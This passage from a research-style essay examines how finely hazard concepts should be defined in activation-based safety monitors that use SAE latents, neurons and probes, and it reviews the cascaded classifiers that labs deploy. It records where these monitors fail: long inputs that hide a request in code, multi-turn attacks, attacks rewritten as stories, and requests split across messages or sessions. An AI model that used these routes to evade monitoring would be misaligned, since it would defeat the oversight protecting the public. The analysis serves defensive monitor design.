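Zhang and Wang then consider cases where the number of latents doesn't match the number of concepts at a layer. With too few latents, some concepts have no latent or some latents cover several concepts. With too many, some latents are dead or several latents stand for the same concept. So if someone knew the number of concepts, the framework would give the right dictionary size.

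But the number of concepts depends on how finely somebody divides the subject. Suppose a dictionary has five latents for five kinds of request about biological weapons. If the list of concepts has a single entry for biological weapons, four of the latents are redundant. If the list has five entries, the same dictionary is exactly right, and one with a single broad latent would fail. Zhang and Wang accept this, saying that monosemanticity applies to a set of concepts "fixed at a stated explanatory granularity". Someone therefore has to choose the level of detail before using their criteria to check a dictionary, because the criteria don't determine it.

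This fits well with Leask and colleagues' finding, using meta-SAEs, that large dictionaries contain latents built from broader concepts. "Einstein" can be one unit for someone looking for mentions of Einstein and several units for someone looking for scientists.

#### Latents that differ in when they fire but not in what they do

Zhang and Wang also found a pattern they call feature sharding, in which several latents have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In the sample, the first fired 316 times, the second fired 57 times, and both fired together only 7 times. The similarity between their decoder directions was 0.74, but between their encoders it was only 0.21.

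They then added the two directions separately, in equal amounts, to 18 prompts where neither latent was active. The model's score for the word "aim" rose by an average of 0.56 with one direction and 0.61 with the other, and the two patterns of change had a similarity of 0.94. So although the SAE separates the contexts, the later layers respond to the two directions in much the same way.

A developer who finds several narrow latents for one hazard can compare their effects on the output. If the effects are the same, the latents may be pieces of one broader concept that the SAE has divided by context, and watching only one would miss the others. If the effects differ, the model is more likely to use the narrow distinction. The test can't find pieces that the dictionary lacks, and a single pair of grammatical latents is little evidence for a general rule. But in Zhang and Wang's wider analysis,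 about a fifth of the pairs with similar decoder directions also fired in largely separate places, so the pattern isn't confined to that pair.

A developer might also prioritize the latents that contribute most to the total activity, on the theory that these are closest to the model's own units. Zhang and Wang advise checking them carefully. They tested more than 600 SAEs by giving a language model a latent's label and asking it to rank three passages by how strongly the latent fired. It ranked all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest, compared with about 17% for guessing. The gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs didn't clearly show it, but dominant latents should have scored higher than the rest if they were the model's basic units.

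### How well random dictionaries do

If learned latents reveal the model's own concepts, they should do much better than latents with random parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. One baseline fixes the decoder directions at random values and trains everything else. Another fixes the encoder weights, so training can adjust each latent's threshold but not the direction it detects. A looser version of the first baseline lets each decoder direction move but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

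The headline comparison is close:

| Test | Trained SAE | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Concept detection with few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test replaces some of the latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. A baseline that can match a trained SAE on this test seems to show that learned directions are worth very little.

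However, directions in the softer baseline can still learn a lot. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a real feature at right angles to that point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is far above chance. The stricter baselines did worse on several tests, so training the directions clearly helps. With fully random decoder directions, variance explained fell to 0.58, and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62.

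The stricter baselines did surprisingly well at detecting concepts with a single latent. At one sparsity setting, an SAE with random decoder directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained SAE, and one with a random encoder scored 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a topic by chance. A latent can work as a detector even if its decoder direction is unrelated to the model's own concepts, so good detection is weak evidence about the level at which the model works.

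The paper presents its results as a criticism of the usual tests rather than a verdict against SAEs, which seems right. The results remove one reason to believe that a well-labelled latent is one of the model's own units, but they cast little doubt on tests of a particular direction, such as the one Chanin and colleagues ran on the latent for "short". Researchers could run a similar check on the harm latent in Claude by repeating the attribution with a dictionary whose decoder directions are random. If a broad harm latent ranked first again, the original result would be weaker evidence of how Claude refuses requests.

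### Neurons as the network's own units

Somebody has to choose the size of an SAE because it is an extra network, whereas a model's neurons are already part of the model. Each neuron adds a fixed direction to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Interpretability researchers moved away from neurons because they seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but several results from 2026 suggest that researchers gave up on them too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and used neurons to trace the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour.

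Nick Cammarata makes the boldest case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts turns out to respond to V-shapes. Other neurons seem to gain related jobs during training. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

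Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, supplied more systematic evidence from a newer Qwen model. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. A language model given a short description of a neuron could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. (This is an easier comparison than a hazard monitor faces, because the hard cases for a monitor are harmless texts on the same subject.)

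Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog published similar findings in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what they add to the output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results weaken the old argument that a developer has to train a dictionary before looking for concepts, but researchers disagree about how to count single-meaning neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 sampled neurons in GPT-2 XL, where the 2023 project could interpret 1.7%. This comparison is fairer than one using the 90% figure, which is for a different model. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that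 Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on what counts as "one thing", and Tigges and colleagues make the same point about their own work.

#### Whether neurons would settle the level

That concession matters more for choosing what to monitor than whether the true share is 70% or 90%. A neuron for vehicles and a neuron for one model of car can both have a single purpose. So showing that neurons have a single purpose doesn't show that they are equally broad, or that any is as broad as the hazard a developer cares about.

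Neurons also seem to become narrower as models grow. Cammarata trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This closely resembles feature splitting, except that it results from a larger model rather than a larger dictionary. If the same happens with hazards, the "model's own level" will change from one model to the next, even though the hazard is the same.

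Even a single neuron can cover more than one level. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Lowering the detection threshold would turn it from a detector for the Titanic into something closer to a detector for ships and machines of the period, so the developer's threshold partly determines how broad the concept is.

The answer can also depend on whether one looks at a neuron's input or its output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds the name "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in unrelated text about who wrote the Gospel of John. Judged by its output, the neuron has one clear purpose, but a monitor that used it to detect password cracking would also flag the text about the Gospel. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many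 neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. A specific hazardous fact may therefore have no neuron of its own, and a monitor might need to track a group of neurons.

In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. A Claude agent or a similarity search chose the neurons using the passages that activated them, their automatically generated descriptions and the words they added to the output. The chosen neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so they are useful when a developer has no labels. But both selection methods still needed a description of what to look for, and a broader description would have selected different neurons.

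Neurons are therefore better grounded than a dictionary in one respect, since nobody chose how many there would be, but a developer still has to choose among them. Cammarata expects something similar for other safety concepts. The essay, in a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*, calls "deception" a useful starting label but predicts that the parts of a model behind deceptive behaviour have a finer structure that also matters for safety. "Biological weapons" could well be the same kind of label, because the model might use finer parts to write an answer and a much broader concept of harm to refuse one.

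## Matching the level to the decision a monitor supports

The model's internals don't determine how broad a hazard concept should be, so a developer can start from what will happen when the monitor flags a conversation. It might log the conversation, send it to a reviewer, block the answer, or count it towards suspending the account. An unnecessary log entry takes up some storage and slightly reduces the user's privacy, while an unnecessary suspension could cut a microbiologist off from a tool they use every day. The effect of a miss also depends on the action. When a monitor that blocks answers misses a harmful one, the user receives it, but a monitor that only logs conversations for later review would not have stopped that answer anyway. The same monitor can therefore be accurate enough for logging and far too inaccurate for suspending accounts.

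### When an alarm justifies an action

Let $p$ be the probability that a message is harmful, given what the monitor has measured. Let $F$ be the cost of acting on a harmless message and $M$ the cost of failing to act on a harmful one. Acting costs $(1-p)F$ on average, and doing nothing costs $pM$, so acting is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so the developer doesn't have to put an absolute value on either. $M$ should include only the harm that the action would have prevented.

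Suppose that letting a hazardous message through does 200 units of harm, and that either a review or a block would prevent this. Reviewing a harmless message takes a few minutes, which counts as 1 unit of harm, so review is worthwhile when $p$, the probability that the message is hazardous, is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. Blocking a harmless message does 50 units of harm because a legitimate user loses the answer, so blocking is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 50/250, or 20%.

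In the invented example with five kinds of hazard, about 8% of the broad latent's alarms were true, compared with 64% for the list of narrow latents. With these costs, the totals are:

| Monitor and action | Cost of false alarms | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad latent, review | 9,990 | 170,000 | 160,010 |
| Broad latent, block | 499,500 | 170,000 | −329,500 |
| Narrow latents, block | 25,000 | 180,000 | 155,000 |

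The broad latent is well worth having as a trigger for review, but blocking on it would do more harm than good.

These totals treat all alarms from one monitor alike. In practice, $p$ might be 30% when the broad latent is strongly active and 1% when it is barely active, so a developer could block the strong cases and review the rest. This requires knowing the probability of harm, but a latent's activity and a probe's raw score are not probabilities. The developer can estimate the probability by grouping labelled messages by activity or score and calculating the share of each group that is harmful, adjusted for how rare harmful messages are in real traffic.

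The burden of each review also depends on how many reviews are needed. At five minutes each, reviewing the broad latent's 10,840 alarms would take about 900 hours. If the reviewers can't keep up, each false alarm also delays the review of a real one, which makes a narrower monitor more attractive.

Developers rarely publish their cost estimates, but the weights that Kramár and colleagues used for Google's cyber-attack probes imply one. They chose each probe's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of two error rates, with a weight of 5 on missed attacks and 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic. This seems to put false alarms first. But if a share $\pi$ of messages are attacks, the average cost per message is

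$$\pi M \times \text{miss rate} + (1 - \pi) F \times \text{false-alarm rate}$$

If one message in 10,000 is an attack, weights of 5 on misses and 50 on false alarms make a missed attack count about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm. An earlier version used a weight of 1 on misses. With that weight, the probe that was later selected missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%, but it raised false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%.

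### Topic, step and intent

A monitor for biology in general flags doctors, students and vaccine researchers as well as attackers. Raising the threshold may not help, because a virologist's question can be more explicitly about pathogens than an attacker's.

Google's probes had the same problem with cybersecurity. The selected probe raised false alarms on 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, such as requests to explain a past data breach. *Constitutional Classifiers++* similarly reports that Anthropic's linear probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate language-model classifiers did. The average false-alarm rate can therefore be very low even when most of the errors fall on people in a few professions.

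An alarm for a single step avoids many of these errors, but it works only if the step appears in a recognisable form. A user could split the step across messages that each look like ordinary laboratory work, and none would score high enough to trigger the alarm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes this tactic in its cybersecurity threat model, where a user combines individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.

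*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a version that fits in one prompt, in which attackers scattered pieces of a request through harmless-looking code and had the model put them together. Anthropic responded with a classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt, since the pieces are often assembled in the answer. Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against this classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. That is about half the rate, although two cases are too few to be confident about the size of the improvement. The method also can't help if the pieces never appear together in one conversation.

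A broad alarm is more likely to fire on each part of a divided request, so it could help find the sequence. But it will also fire on nearly everything a microbiologist writes, so suspending accounts that trigger it often would mostly punish microbiologists. It would be better to use the alarm to choose which conversation histories a reviewer or a more capable model should read as a whole.

Neither kind of alarm establishes intent. If 1,000 legitimate researchers ask about a certain step for every attacker who does, all in the same words, then only 1 in 1,001 alarms from a perfect detector for that step would involve an attacker. A narrower concept wouldn't improve this, because nothing in the text separates the two groups. By the cost rule, blocking everyone would be justified only if helping one attacker did more than 1,000 times as much harm as refusing one researcher. That may well be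 true for the gravest hazards, but people have to judge it separately, because no latent measures the relative harms.

OpenAI's policies partly avoid the question of intent. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI argues that a simple choice between answering and refusing works badly for subjects like biology, because a general answer may be safe when a detailed one isn't. It therefore trains the model to keep its output safe, whatever the user's purpose. OpenAI also vets organisations that need riskier biological assistance and gives them a more permissive configuration. These approaches take into account how detailed the answer is and who is asking, which a topic or step alarm on the user's message doesn't capture.

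### Cheap checks followed by careful ones

A developer can use a cascade of checks instead of a single alarm. The first check uses little compute and runs on all traffic, passing some of it to a more careful check that uses more compute. A false alarm from the first check wastes only some computing time, so $F$ is small and the first check can be broad.

The cheap check still limits what the whole system can catch. If it passes on a share $r_1$ of harmful messages, and the careful check catches a share $r_2$ of those, then

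$$\text{recall} = r_1 \times r_2$$

With $r_1$ at 80%, a fifth of the harmful messages go undetected even if the careful second check is perfect. Absorption is therefore particularly damaging in the first check, because messages containing an absorbed kind of hazard would never reach the second check, which could recognise them.

#### A very broad target

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tested monitoring for a very broad concept. An interaction is high-stakes if the model's output or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. This includes threats to other people, but also ordinary requests for medical or investment advice. An alarm therefore shows where a mistake would matter, whether or not anyone means harm.

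Researchers trained probes to detect high-stakes cases from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using examples written by GPT-4o, and tested them on six other datasets, including medical records and conversations about mental health. The best probes ranked examples about as well as language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using roughly a millionth of the compute. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model.

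McKenzie and colleagues concluded that such a probe can't be used alone where false alarms affect users directly. They suggested using it as an initial filter with a false-alarm rate of 20–40%, at which it catches far more. That would be reasonable for a developer who would otherwise run a language model on all traffic, but the model would still have to process at least a fifth of the harmless traffic.

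They also tried a cascade that sends the messages with scores closest to the median to a language model, then averages the two scores. With the same amount of compute, this beat either method alone. The choice of the median probably depends on their test data, where half the examples were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the classes. In real traffic, where a hazard might be one message in 10,000, the median message would be harmless, and the cascade would send the wrong messages to the language model.

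#### Google's probes and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds instead. The cascade treats a message as harmless if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if it is above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. The best cascade sent about 8% of messages to Flash and had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the uncertainty was large. Because the probe can also raise an alarm by itself, the upper threshold needs to meet the standard for whatever action follows.

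The researchers reported errors separately for several kinds of input. These are some of the results for three probes and for Flash with a written instruction:

| | Averaged linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Long attacks missed | 99% | 88% | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63% | 36% | 26% | 14% |
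| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 48% | 43% | 42% | 21% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

The long attacks hid a harmful request among software code, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. All three probes had been trained only on shorter inputs. The linear and attention probes failed because they average over the whole prompt. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so a short passage can still trigger it.

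Relying on the highest score carries the opposite risk, because any one of a million tokens could score high by accident. One variant caught every long attack but also falsely flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. An attention probe trained directly on long inputs worked well, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs.

The length problem does not depend on how broad the concept is. A developer who compared a broad and a narrow latent only on short messages could choose well between them and still end up with a monitor that fails on long documents.

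### The monitors that OpenAI and Anthropic run

OpenAI published figures for a two-stage biology monitor in the system card for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product that could browse the web and use other tools. A fast classifier checked whether content was related to biology. If it was, a reasoning model decided where it belonged in a taxonomy of biological threats with three main categories:

- **Biological weaponisation:** help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
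- **High-risk dual use:** help that gives real assistance in making, modifying or spreading a self-replicating biological agent, even for a purpose such as a vaccine.
- **Low-risk dual use:** general scientific explanations that wouldn't directly enable laboratory work.

The biology classifier had 96% recall and 74% precision at detecting biology, so flagging a lecturer who is preparing a class on cell division would count as correct. The reasoning model had 84% recall and 65% precision at separating dangerous assistance from other biology. OpenAI tested on deliberately difficult cases, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, so these figures don't describe ordinary traffic. The 96% recall also may not apply to harmful requests, since people who disguise a request may make it look less like biology.

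The September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a similar system that covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Several topic classifiers run side by side, some of them reading the model's activations, and if any one flags the content, it goes to a reasoning model that can block the response. For higher-risk uses, classifiers on the activations can also pause an answer while another check determines whether it is harmful. A false alarm from these classifiers delays the user only briefly, so a sensitive trigger makes sense. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated review, and sometimes a manual one, before OpenAI restricts or bans them.

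OpenAI also reports outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. The protected version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. These figures include refusals by the model itself, so they don't measure the monitor alone. If one such request in 10,000 were harmful, the change would be worth making only if a miss were at least about 2,200 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

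Anthropic's cascade first runs a low-compute linear probe trained to detect harmful exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, rather than all exchanges about a subject such as biology. If the probe's score is high enough, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second model, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

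So the careful stage let through about 99 of every 100 exchanges it examined. The 0.05% includes any correct refusals, so it is an upper limit on the share of traffic refused by mistake. It doesn't measure recall. The best evidence on recall is a test with about 1,700 hours of attempted jailbreaks, which found one serious vulnerability and no method that worked on all eight target questions.

#### Making a false alarm cheaper

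Anthropic has since accepted more false alarms for its strongest models. It says its classifiers block a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests for extra assurance, and that it made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reports fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than Fable 5 had at launch, but Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

A wide margin is easier to justify if users can still get some help after a false alarm. Bansal, in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, reports that flagged requests go to a weaker model, and that this happened less than 5% of the time at launch. When OpenAI tightened the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, it likewise let users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex retry blocked requests on less capable models.

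In the invented example, suppose that switching to a weaker model reduces the harm of a false alarm from 50 units to 5. The share of alarms that must be true to justify acting then falls from 20% to about 2.4%. The broad latent, at 8%, would now justify the switch, but still not a full block. This works only if the weaker model can't give dangerous help itself.

#### Whether they use SAE latents

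None of these published designs is described as using SAE latents. The probes by McKenzie and colleagues, Google and Anthropic all read raw activations. OpenAI says its classifiers monitor patterns in the model's activations but doesn't specify whether they use an SAE. Goodfire's detector for Rakuten did use SAE latents, but it looked for personal information, a much more clearly defined target than dangerous intent.

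Laboratories may have good reasons for this, since they have plenty of labelled examples and direct probes usually do at least as well when labels are available. Their experience supports running a broad check that takes little compute before a careful one, but it provides no direct evidence about which latent to use for the first check or whether absorption would cause serious misses there.

### A procedure for choosing the level

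No published study appears to compare broad and narrow hazard latents in a working monitor, so a developer would have to run the comparison. Some steps in the following procedure have good evidence behind them, while others are only inferences from results on other subjects.

1. **Write the policy category and the action.** The category should say what is prohibited, what is allowed and what falls in between, as OpenAI's biological taxonomy does. The developer should also decide what each alarm will trigger and estimate the ratio of the two error costs. Laboratories already write such categories, and the cost rule follows from arithmetic, but nobody has shown experimentally that starting this way leads to a better choice of latent.

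2. **List the known kinds.** These should include kinds of hazardous request, harmless requests that resemble them, and different forms of input, such as long documents, other languages and requests spread over several turns. Google's results are strong evidence for including different forms. Listing kinds of hazard by subject is an inference from absorption, which researchers have measured mainly on spelling. The list will be incomplete, so it's sensible to keep a broad alarm for logging or review even if a narrow one decides what to block.

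3. **Measure recall for each kind separately.** Google's selected probe missed 3% of long attacks and 42% of attacks rewritten as stories, and an average would have hidden this. The developer should measure false alarms separately too, on ordinary traffic and on legitimate specialists. Small samples can mislead here. If a latent catches all 60 examples of one kind, its true miss rate could still be nearly 5%. Similarly, it takes about 3,000 harmless messages without a single alarm to be reasonably sure that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

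4. **Compare levels and dictionary sizes on held-out data.** The candidates should include a broad latent, several narrow ones, a combination of both, and a direct probe, with latents from at least two dictionary sizes. Each should face the same limit on false alarms or the same costs. The test data should come from a different source than the data used to choose the latents and thresholds. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained the same kind of probe for harmful content on three public collections, and its F1 was 99% on one but only 83% and 84% on the others. There is good evidence for using varied test data and for including a direct probe. Comparing dictionary sizes is sensible because splitting and absorption both change with size, but its benefit for hazard monitoring is untested.

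5. **Repeat the tests after each model update.** OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model, because activation patterns differ between models. An SAE latent should need at least as much care. A new model usually needs a new dictionary, and the latent with the same label may cover different cases, so the developer should run the whole comparison again instead of looking for the old label. That last piece of advice is an inference from how dictionaries split and absorb concepts, since nobody seems to have followed a hazard latent through a series of model updates.
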